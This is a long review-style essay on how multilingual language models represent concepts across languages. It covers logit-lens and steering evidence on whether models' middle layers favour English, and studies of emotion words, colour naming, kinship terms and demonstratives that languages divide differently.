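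Four small models with twelve layers each were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other languages divided the rest equally. In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A fifth model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, showed the same rise and fall, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. English is therefore not necessary for a shared space, although it might still shape the space in models trained mostly on English.

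Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, but they did not compare different kinds of architecture, so their experiments cannot establish this. A smaller model with four layers did not show the rise and fall, which they take as a sign that a model needs a certain size. But that model also learned from simple children's stories rather than web pages, so depth was not the only difference.

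The entropy score also measures how widely a feature is shared across languages, not which distinctions it preserves. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions a brother, in any language, would get a high score, even though it responds the same way to Korean *hyeong* (a male's older brother) and *namdongsaeng* (younger brother). A feature for older brothers only would get a lower score if few languages had a word that activated it. Scores in the middle layers can therefore be high even if the model has lost the distinctions that one community makes and others don't.

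### Circuits that work in several languages

The circuits for completing a sentence about the four seasons included multilingual clusters of features in the middle layers for prompts in all five languages. When the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece" or *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), the features were mostly specific to one language. This fits the embedding data, in which prepositions were among the words that matched their translations least well.

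The model with 20% English seems to have kept one connection peculiar to Arabic. Its Arabic features linked *qalb* ("heart") to an older sense of change or transformation, a link that an English speaker's concept of a heart doesn't have. Harrasse and colleagues describe this as recovering a deep etymological relation. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned the link from current usage, since Arabic writers still use the same spelling for turning something over.

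A model also can't make much use of a shared concept in a language whose text doesn't activate it. When 90% of the training text was English, the model failed to complete the Arabic version of 'The opposite of "men" is', and a cluster of features for men and women was missing from the circuit. The model gave the right answer when the researchers activated the cluster artificially. When English made up only 50% of the training text, the cluster appeared in Arabic without this intervention. Tokenization adds to the problem. For instance, the tokenizer splits the Arabic for "radar" into three fragments, so the first few layers have to reassemble words before later layers can process their meaning.

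An earlier case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, found much the same structure as in the small research models. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing "small" with "hot" worked in the same way, as did changing the output language while keeping the rest.

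These interventions suggest that the model represents the task, the concept and the language separately. However, to get synonyms, the researchers had to raise the new features to about six times their normal activity, so the features probably capture only part of what the model does.

The same researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese. Larger models may therefore share more between languages, but the comparison covered only two models, both far behind the leading models of 2026. Another limitation is that Claude translated the paragraphs itself, and a model's own translations may well preserve whatever it already treats as the same in both languages and drop the rest.

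### The concepts in the experiments

Nearly all the patching evidence concerns nouns that translate easily. According to Körner and colleagues, earlier studies used about a hundred concepts that people could picture, such as a book or a lemon. Their own list has 398 concepts, including abstract ones like poverty, and comes from a collection that human translators had already translated into every language in the study. Like the word lists in the embedding studies, this list probably leaves out concepts that only one language names. Körner and colleagues note that other kinds of words may behave differently.

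The tasks are also simple. Translation relies on the meaning two words have in common, which favors a shared representation. Körner and colleagues say that the shared space may work differently when a model reasons or writes freely. Wu and colleagues used whole sentences, but their translators had aimed to give each pair the same meaning.

Even within this range, a correct translation is weak evidence that two concepts match. Thompson and colleagues found that "feather" has rather different neighbours in different languages, yet a model that translates "feather" as *plume* would be marked correct. Similarly, if researchers averaged the hidden states for *hyeong*, "brother" and the French *frère* and patched the result into a translation from Estonian to English, the model would write "brother" and they would count it as a success. They would learn much more by patching the average into a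 Korean sentence about a man and his male sibling, where the model would have to choose between *hyeong* (older brother) and *namdongsaeng* (younger brother).

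## Whether the shared space is English

Harrasse and colleagues found a shared concept space in a small model trained without any English, which shows that such a space doesn't have to be English. But most models learn from far more English than any other language, so English could still shape the concept space shared across languages.

The claim that a model "thinks in English" could mean three things. It could mean that the model's middle-layer hidden states are closer to English words than to words of other languages. It could mean that the model's processing is best developed for English, so it does better in other languages when it handles them in an English-like way. Or it could mean that the model sorts things by English category boundaries in every language. Only the claim about category boundaries amounts to inheriting the English ontology, but most of the evidence is about which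 words the hidden states are closest to.

### Reading words from the middle layers

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier hidden state:

P(token at layer j) = softmax(W · norm(hⱼ))

hⱼ is the hidden state after layer *j*, and norm rescales it as the model does before its final step. *W* contains a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's list by the hidden state gives the token a score, which is higher when the two point in similar directions.

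Softmax magnifies small differences between scores. Suppose "flower" scores 10, its Chinese equivalent, *hua*, scores 8, and every other token scores far lower. "Flower" then gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸), or about 88% of the probability. A reading that looks overwhelmingly English can therefore come from a hidden state only somewhat closer to the English word.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens to test whether Llama 2 relies on English when neither its input nor its output is English. The model's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* without one. In the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the lens shows no sensible translation in the early layers. Later layers show "flower", although that word is not in the prompt, and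 the last ones show the Chinese word *hua*.

The researchers also asked the model to repeat words and to fill in words missing from sentences. They used 139 Chinese words and smaller sets of German, French and Russian words, and tested three sizes of Llama 2. The table shows the results for the largest version, which has 80 layers, when it translated into Chinese.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Dominant language |
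|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so complete uncertainty about the next token would be about 15 bits. The lens reveals almost nothing in the first half of the model. The English phase also appeared in most languages when the model only had to copy a word. In Chinese, though, the correct word became more likely at about the same point as its English equivalent.

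### Concepts biased towards English

Wendler and colleagues considered whether Llama 2 translates everything into English, thinks, and translates back, but they proposed something weaker. They measured how much of each hidden state affects token scores, relative to the amount expected for a token's own list of numbers. The measure stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese became more probable than English. The lens therefore can't read much of what the middle layers contain, which could include the context, the output language or finer details of the concept.

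They interpret the middle layers as working with concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words, because the model was trained on so much English. They call English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". This fits the later patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, in which the model could still use a concept averaged over several languages.

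"Biased towards English" could still mean very little. In the sketch that Wendler and colleagues use to explain their idea, the English word for "sweet" scores higher than the Chinese word because its list of numbers has a larger component for sweetness. The difference is in the two words' positions, and English and Chinese speakers could both accept the concept of sweetness that the words share.

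Tokenization also affects the result. Every Chinese word in the study was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The English phase seemed weaker where a language had tokens of its own. But missing tokens can't fully explain the English phase, since it appeared in Chinese translation too.

### Content words, function words and steering

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined models as they wrote whole sentences, since completing a word list is an unusual task. Given the beginning of a French sentence about a boat, Llama 3.1 70B continued with the calm water of a lake and then the sun. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote the French words. It did not show English first for *du* ("of the") or *le* ("the").

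The researchers then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the hidden states. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya was trained on 23 languages, while Schut and colleagues list Gemma 2 as trained only on English. Training languages don't fully explain these differences, since English equivalents appeared more often in Mixtral than in Llama 3.1 even for French and German, which both models were trained on.

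Nouns and verbs passed through English-like states most often, while prepositions, articles and other function words seldom did in Llama 3.1 and Aya. This is plausible because function words depend heavily on the grammar of the surrounding sentence. The method cannot show which language the model has selected when a word is spelled the same in both, such as "water" in Dutch and English.

English function words do appear in some conditions. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) traced a model going from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The lens gave English function words about 1% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. For Russian output, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% until layer 23, then rose to 38% at the next layer and 97% by layer 33. Activation patching also suggested an early default to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin script.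 But these prompts started from English, so some of the English in the middle layers could be carried over from the input.

To test whether English-like states affect the output, Schut and colleagues made steering vectors for 72 topic words from sentences in five languages. They added each vector while a model wrote, and counted the result as a success if the sentence contained the topic word and made sense. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the shared space favored no language, the vectors would have worked about equally well.

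Wu and colleagues found that English vectors for "good" and "bad" worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones. The two results are compatible if a model represents pleasantness well in every language but more specific topics better in English. Because the model was trained on more English, it may extract a cleaner representation of "animal" from ten English sentences than from ten Dutch ones. English would then be the best-developed source of the concept, but we still wouldn't know whether the model's category of animals matches that of English speakers or Dutch speakers, if the two differ at all.

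### Moving into and out of the shared space

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for the parts of a model that move text into and out of the shared space. They gave Llama 3 8B the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The languages occupied separate regions in the early layers, came together in the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others.

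A neuron is a single unit whose activity adds a particular direction to the hidden state. Tezuka and Inoue scored neurons by how far they moved a sentence's hidden state towards the shared region, then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, 0.2% of the total. After that, the model represented a sentence and its translation only slightly more similarly than two unrelated sentences, particularly for Japanese and Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

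This is good evidence that a few neurons are largely responsible for bringing languages together, but it can't show that they bring them to English. The researchers assumed an English-centred space from the start and defined its centre as the average of the hidden states for English and the other language, so the centre is partly English by definition. Japanese and Korean may converge incompletely because the model preserves their distinctions between concepts, but it could also be preserving only information about script and grammar.

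### Problems with the lens

The logit lens can translate a hidden state only into tokens. If the state represents a man's older brother and no token means exactly that, the lens will return the nearest available word, which may well be "brother". English words have an advantage because vocabularies like Llama 2's give them more whole tokens, and because training has adjusted those tokens' vectors far more often. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) adds that readings can be unreliable, especially in early layers, because training never prepares middle-layer hidden states for the model's final step. The model also does not necessarily use every word that the lens can decode.

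*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states in up to 12 models. The first was the logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first learns to convert a middle-layer hidden state into an estimate of the final one. The third compared each hidden state with the typical hidden states of each language to find the closest match, without decoding it into words.

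The plain lens found more English, while the resemblance-based method more often identified the language of the prompt. The two methods disagreed most on moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, when the resemblance-based method identified a language other than the prompt's, it was almost never English. Results also varied among models in ways that couldn't be predicted from how multilingual each model was. Tuning models to follow instructions made little difference, which suggests that any English bias comes mainly from pretraining.

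The tuned lens found less English too, but it has the opposite weakness. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could convert a real English phase into the output language and hide it. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a hidden state's language directly. Their models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers set by training.

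*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem especially clearly in two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. The study used lenses that, like the tuned lens, have to learn a conversion from sample text. When Qwen read a Chinese sentence asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, two lenses applied to the same hidden state gave different results: the one fitted to English text returned "London", and the one fitted to Chinese text returned the Chinese name for London.

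In Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses returned different top words for 51% to 80% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. In Ministral, they differed for 64% to 100%, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens returned mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters. A researcher who used only one of these lenses might have concluded that Qwen was working in that lens's language.

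He and colleagues also broke each word's score into contributions from underlying features. At the layer of the London example, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top words for 75% of prompts. The top words therefore often expressed the same content in different languages. The plain logit lens isn't trained on sample text, so this criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But it relies on *W*, which the model learned from its own mixture of languages and which could favour the majority language in a similar way.

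### Models with more Japanese or Chinese

If English words are nearest because English dominates the training text, a different mixture of languages should bring other words closer. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of the same size. Swallow is a version of Llama 2 with further training, mostly on Japanese, and the table gives the mixture for that further training.

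| Model | English text | Japanese text | Language in the middle layers when writing Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | Mainly Japanese |

The researchers also tested LLM-jp on writing French and Chinese, which were not among its main training languages. The lens showed more English than Japanese when the output was French, and more Japanese than English when it was Chinese. The model seems to use whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language. Script may explain part of this, though, because Chinese and Japanese share many characters. The researchers chose words that the two languages write differently, but the words in their own example, for "principle", share their first character. Swallow was also less consistent, and its middle layers showed more Japanese when it translated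 Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese.

These results suggest that the nearest words come from whichever languages supply most of the training text, and they count against the idea that models need English as an internal language. Chinese models give this some support. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen-3, a newer Swallow model and CAT-Thinking, a model built to reason in Japanese. On inspection, CAT-Thinking's tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers, while Qwen-3 and Swallow produced many Chinese ones. This comparison is informal because the researchers couldn't reliably separate Chinese from Japanese tokens and only counted English against everything else.

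### English as the best-developed route

Even if a model doesn't need English, it may work better in an English-like way. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At intervals through each model, they used the lens to compare the probabilities of the same answers in the prompt's language and in English.

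Lim and colleagues found that small models favoured English in the middle layers, while larger ones favoured the prompt's language. Gemma 2 27B did so from layer 22 onward, which seems to contradict Schut and colleagues, who found that this model passed through English more than any other they tested. But Schut and colleagues counted any appearance of an English equivalent, while Lim and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole answers. Lim and colleagues' prompts also listed the possible answers in the prompt's language, which probably made those wordings more likely in the middle layers.

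The answers that the lens read in English were usually more accurate and more stable from layer to layer, whichever language the model favoured. Models also tended to score worse in languages for which they leaned further from English. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because a language with very little training text might both score badly and stay separate from the others. But Lim and colleagues also added a steering vector that pushed hidden states towards English, which improved the smaller models' results. Pushing the other way made results clearly worse.

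Mathematical reasoning shows a similar pattern. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems in 11 languages to three versions of Qwen 2.5 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They cut off the models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. With no written reasoning, the largest model solved about a fifth of the problems at the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. With only part of its reasoning, it did much worse in Swahili and Telugu.

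The lens showed the correct number rising through the layers similarly in every language. Hidden states also resembled the English ones more in languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and Russian, than in Japanese or Telugu. In German, the similarity to English was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it didn't come only from reaching the same number.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of an English-centred pathway, but their comparison is not a strong test of that. They compare each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, which for German include Swahili and Telugu. German might be closer than that average to any language with a lot of training text. Repeating the comparison with Chinese in place of English would be more informative, especially since Qwen comes from a Chinese company.

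*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, that explicitly translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. When the researchers took away the translation tool and controlled for the length of the agents' work, the three models that relied heavily on English became less consistent across languages, but the one that relied on it least did not. When told to reason in the task's language, the models complied less than 1% of the time.

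The evidence that English is the best-developed route is therefore fairly good, at least for smaller models. But the tests used sums, which have the same answer in Thai as in English, and translated multiple-choice questions, which have the same correct option in every language. A model can score well on such tests by handling all languages alike, and it would lose no marks for applying an English category where Thai speakers would use a different one.

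### English words and English boundaries

A simple example shows why English words can be nearest to a hidden state even when the model doesn't divide concepts where English does. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers: how strongly it represents a male sibling, whether he is older (positive) or younger (negative), and how close the model is to writing Korean. The token for "brother" is (1, 0, 0). The tokens for *hyeong* (a man's older brother) and *namdongsaeng* (younger brother) are (0.6, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.5, 0.8). The lens scores a token by multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the token and adding the results.

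| Hidden state | "brother" | *hyeong* | *namdongsaeng* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, older brother (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Middle layer, younger brother (1, −0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Late layer, older brother (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Late layer, younger brother (1, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Middle layer, age lost (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

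In the middle layer, the lens returns "brother" for both siblings, even though the model still distinguishes them and later produces the correct Korean word for each. The lens would also return "brother" if the model had lost the age distinction completely, so the top word doesn't show whether the model has the Korean categories or only the English one. The scores of the Korean words do differ in this example, so a researcher could tell the cases apart by looking beyond the top word. In a real model, age might instead be represented in one of the many directions that the lens can't detect.

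Conversely, a model that learned Korean mainly from translated English text might have Korean words nearest to its internal representations in every layer and still distinguish siblings only as an English speaker would. Having English words nearest in the middle layers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to divide concepts as English does.

A model that processes other languages through English is more likely to divide concepts as English does, but it doesn't have to. An agent that translates a Korean sentence into written English may well reduce *hyeong* to "brother" and lose the fact that he is older before it starts planning. A hidden state isn't limited to the meanings of English words, so it can be English-like overall and still encode that he is older. Models probably keep such a distinction more often when it helped them predict their training text.

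The closest example of English content overriding another culture's comes from Zhong and colleagues, who asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools typically start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. Swallow showed the wrong month in a single layer, and LLM-jp never did. This is only one example, and it concerns a fact rather than a concept. Llama 2 could have had exactly the Japanese concept of a school year and still associated it with the wrong month at first.

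None of these studies directly tests which language's concept boundaries a model uses. Wendler and colleagues chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, such as "flower". This excludes most concepts that take a phrase to express in English. They proposed further experiments on colexification and on words that carry different emotions in different languages. Such experiments would have to use concepts that the two languages divide differently, and check whether the hidden states on either side of the boundary stay distinct in the middle layers.

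## What happens to concepts that do not match across languages

Most experiments on the shared space used words that translate easily, so they reveal little about words that don't. When two languages divide the same range of meanings differently, a model could merge the two concepts, keep them apart or lose the less common one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address this more directly, some by examining hidden states and others by checking which words models use.

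### Whether a second language changes English concepts

If a model merges concepts across languages, learning Chinese should change its English concepts. Existing models differ in training text, size and much else, so comparing them can't show whether this happens. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) instead trained 40 small models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

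They illustrate the idea with a wedding dress. An English-only model might place it near white, while a model that has also learned another language might place it nearer to red. To measure such differences, the researchers chose 50 contrasts, such as white–red and individualism–collectivism. Each contrast gives a direction in a model's hidden states, from one word to the other. The researchers then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay along each direction. For a single contrast, the disagreement between two models is:

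D = average over 1,000 concepts of |x·u − x′·u′|

*x* is the hidden state for a concept in the first model, *u* is a unit vector in the direction of the contrast, and *x*·*u* is the concept's position along that direction. The primed symbols are the same quantities in the second model. If "wedding dress" is at 3.0 in one model and 2.2 in the other, it adds 0.8 to the total before averaging.

Two English-only models also disagree if they start training from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted that amount:

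ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only)

Before making the comparison, they used 3,000 other common English words to rotate one model's hidden states into line with the other's. Rotating a concept and a contrast together leaves x·u unchanged, which is presumably why the average ΔD was exactly 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to the initial embeddings or to later hidden states. The agreement between the two versions therefore does not independently support the result. A more flexible mapping, which can stretch as well as rotate, gave 0.580.

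Bilingual training adds text, so the researchers could not match both the amount of English and the total amount of training. They matched one at a time and repeated each comparison with shared and with separate English documents.

| Matched between the models | English documents | Median ΔD | Average D between English-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Shared | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | Separate | 0.18 | 2.26 |
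| Total training | Shared | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Separate | 0.32 | 3.20 |

ΔD was positive for all eight languages in all four setups, and on average it was largest in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that an additional language can change how a model represents English concepts.

The change is small, however. The medians are only 7% to 17% of the disagreement between two English-only models. The smallest median, 0.16, is less than the standard deviation among the English-only comparisons (0.18). On a second measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours and equals 1 for complete disagreement, English-only models differed from each other by 0.772 and from bilingual models by 0.787. Models this small, trained on at most 100 million tokens, evidently don't have very stable concepts even without a second language.

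The researchers trained each bilingual model only once and estimated chance variation from three pairs of English-only models. All eight languages seem to be compared with the same English-only models, so the 32 positive results are not independent. The researchers give examples of different languages moving the same concept in opposite directions, but with one run per language, these reversals could also be due to chance.

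To test whether the effect was cultural, the researchers included 100 words for ordinary physical things, such as body parts. ΔD averaged 0.483 for these words and 0.386 for the 1,000 main concepts, which covered subjects like religion, food and family. If a second language mainly brought in its speakers' cultural associations, one would expect little change in words like "elbow" compared with words like "wedding dress". Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a general change in representation, not a uniquely cultural one.

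Physical words aren't a perfect control, because some of them, such as "feather" and "branch", also match their translations poorly. The models may therefore still have taken on some concept structure from the second language, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Bilingual models that saw as much English as the English-only models trained for twice as many steps, and English-only models also disagreed more after longer training. Bilingual models with the same total training saw half as much English. A helpful test would replace the second language with a very different kind of English, such as court records. If English concepts moved just as far, the second language would not be needed to explain the change.

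### Emotion words without an equivalent

Emotion is a harder test for merging because languages group unpleasant emotions in quite different ways. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, used a hand-built list of Korean and English emotion adjectives. The list included 19 Korean and 27 English gap words, which have no single-word equivalent in the other language. For comparison, they used 209 Korean and 235 English words that do have one.

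The researchers put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and recorded the word's hidden states in models trained only on Korean and English. They then measured how similar these were to the hidden states of the closest word in the other language. If a model had merged a gap word, which has no exact translation, with that closest word, their hidden states should have been about as similar as those of an ordinary word and its translation.

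Gap words were usually less similar to their nearest neighbours than ordinary words were. The researchers combined similarity scores from several models and layers in a classifier, which estimated how likely each word was to be a gap. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, the classifier rated the gap word as the likelier gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English (AUCs of 0.81 and 0.76), compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also flagged some ordinary words. It missed "lovesick" and a Korean adjective that can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory", only one of which lacks an English equivalent.

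This is evidence against complete merging, at least in favourable conditions. The researchers kept the ten combinations of model and layer that best distinguished correct translations from incorrect ones. This criterion did not involve separating gap words, so it did not build in the result, but models that are weaker in either language could separate those words less well. A model trained on a hundred languages might also keep fewer distinctions than one trained on two. And a word could be far from everything in the other language because it is rare and the model learned it badly.

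The results may also depend on which layers are studied. Jung and colleagues used hidden states from the first layer and the last few, but representations of different languages tend to be most similar in the middle layers. A model could therefore represent a Korean emotion separately near the input and output, yet treat it like an English one in the middle. The gap words were generally easier to identify before the researchers rotated one language's embeddings to match the other's, which hints that aligning the languages could blur some of these differences.

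A model that keeps an emotion word separate may still respond poorly to someone who feels that emotion. In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues studied emotion and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Multilingual Language Models Are Not Multicultural*. Models from 2023 are long out of date, but the criticism has persisted. Jung and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lee and colleagues found that English-centric models struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent.

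### Where models draw colour boundaries

Colour allows a more direct test of boundaries because researchers can present people and models with the same chips. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey, choosing from a fixed list of English terms. Most models received each colour as three numbers for its red, green and blue content. Those that accept images also received a coloured square.

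No model matched English speakers perfectly, although Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came close. Many others used simpler colour systems than English speakers do. Two models, versions of Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5, grouped colours in ways that looked more like languages with very little written text than like English. The resemblance more likely arises because simple, efficient ways of dividing colours tend to be similar, whether people or models produce them, than because the models learned from speakers of those languages. A model can answer with English words and still not put the boundaries between colours where English speakers do.

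Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally matched English better. In Olmo 2, the match improved only slightly during pretraining and much more during instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may have taught the model where the boundaries are, or only how to use boundaries it had already learned when answering. The naming task can't distinguish these explanations.

In a second experiment, Imel and Zaslavsky showed a model some colours with random made-up labels, without saying that they were colours, and had it label all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Over the rounds, the random systems became more efficient and more like those of human languages. But only Gemini produced systems across the full range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma, Llama and Qwen drifted towards the simpler end.

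This could matter for communities that have written little. If a model tends to simplify unfamiliar categories, a few examples may not be enough for it to preserve fine distinctions. But the experiment tested learning from examples in a prompt, and training on text might work differently.

Some evidence also suggests that models can change their concept boundaries to suit the language. Imel and Zaslavsky report that Marjieh and colleagues (2024) got several models, including GPT-4, to recover both the English and the Russian colour-naming systems. This fits the idea that a model holds several ontologies and selects one by context, though correct naming alone can't confirm it.

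Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 colours to six small models that process images and asked for names in ten languages. The six models had 21 colour terms in common in English, 22 in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven each in French, Italian and Portuguese. The researchers attribute the difference to training data that favours English and Chinese. That is plausible, since French has more than seven words for colours. But a term counted only if every model used it, so one model with poor French would reduce the total for all six. The researchers also didn't compare the models' names in these languages with those of native speakers, so the counts don't show where any boundary between colours lies.

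The English results are more informative about category boundaries. The language models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of 111 typical colours, but on all 330 chips they agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. A test that uses only typical reds and blues could easily suggest that a model has human colour categories and miss the disagreements near their edges.

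### Kinship terms in greetings and invitations

A model can describe a relative correctly in English and still choose the wrong kinship term in another language. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompt specified the relative exactly, for example as "father's younger brother", who is *chacha* in Hindi, while a father's older brother is *tau*.

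The researchers counted a message as correct if it contained an accepted term in the language's own script. They also gave two of the models four-option multiple-choice questions about the same relatives.

| Model | Wrote an accepted term (%) | Chose the right term from four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3 | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.7 | Not tested |
| Sarvam-M | 40.5 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.1 | 90.7 |
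| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2 | 77.9 |

Guessing can't explain the gap. If GPT-OSS guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it would have to know about 88% of the answers to score 90.7%. But it may have had better ways of eliminating wrong options. In one of the Tamil questions, about a father's younger brother, the other three options were all words for women. A model could answer correctly knowing only which term refers to a man. (GPT-OSS nevertheless chose the word for a husband's sister.)

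Writing the message is also harder for reasons unrelated to kinship. Llama wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, so every one of them failed. In Hindi and Tamil, where it did not have this problem, the gap between choosing and writing was 37 and 21 percentage points, compared with 54 overall. GPT-OSS always used the requested script but still had gaps of 63 points in Hindi, 58 in Korean and 42 in Tamil, so trouble with the script can't fully explain the gap. Pardasani and Singh describe this as a difference between test formats, not as proof that the models' knowledge of the terms is intact.

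Some of the errors suggest that a more common term replaced a less common one. When the prompt asked for a mother's mother, GPT-OSS wrote *dadiji*, the Hindi word for a father's mother, but it was right every time about a father's mother. On average across the five models, accuracy in Hindi was 43 points higher for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. The difference was 90 points for GPT-OSS and only 3 for GLM-5.1.

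No such pattern appeared in Korean. The average difference there was 4 points, which is well within the noise, because Tamil showed a difference of 9 points even though its speakers use the same word for both sides in four of the five pairs. The scoring was also strict. When GPT-OSS wrote *halmeoni* for a mother's mother, it lost the mark for omitting the prefix *oe-*, which specifies the mother's side, even though *halmeoni* is an ordinary word for a grandmother.

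The *dadiji* errors look like the result of two influences combined, with the model treating both grandmothers as one category, as English does, and then choosing the more common Hindi word. English alone would not make the father's side the default, since English speakers don't usually say which side of the family a grandmother comes from. A majority usage within Hindi could have the same effect without English. Because the researchers wrote all the prompts in English, they can't say whether the models would have done better if prompted in Hindi.

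### "This" and "that"

The English words "this" and "that" have close Chinese equivalents, *zhè* and *nà*, but speakers of the two languages may apply them somewhat differently. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tested this with scenes such as a long table with a person at each end, a plate of fruit near each person and another in the middle. One person says, "Eat that plate of fruit", and someone does. The participant, playing one of the two people, then has to say which plates still have fruit.

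The researchers surveyed 160 native speakers of each language, and 40 in each group answered the version that used "this" or "that" without added words like "my". They then gave the same questions to five models from 2025. The table shows how often each group or model chose the plate at the other person's end when the participant said "that" and when the other person said "this".

| | Participant's "that" is far away: English (%) | Chinese (%) | Other person's "this" is near that person: English (%) | Chinese (%) |
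|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 38 | 70 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 20 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 62 | 40 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

English speakers were more consistent about what "that" meant when they said it themselves. Chinese speakers were better at taking the other person's point of view, but they split almost evenly over whether their own *nà* meant the far plate or the near one.

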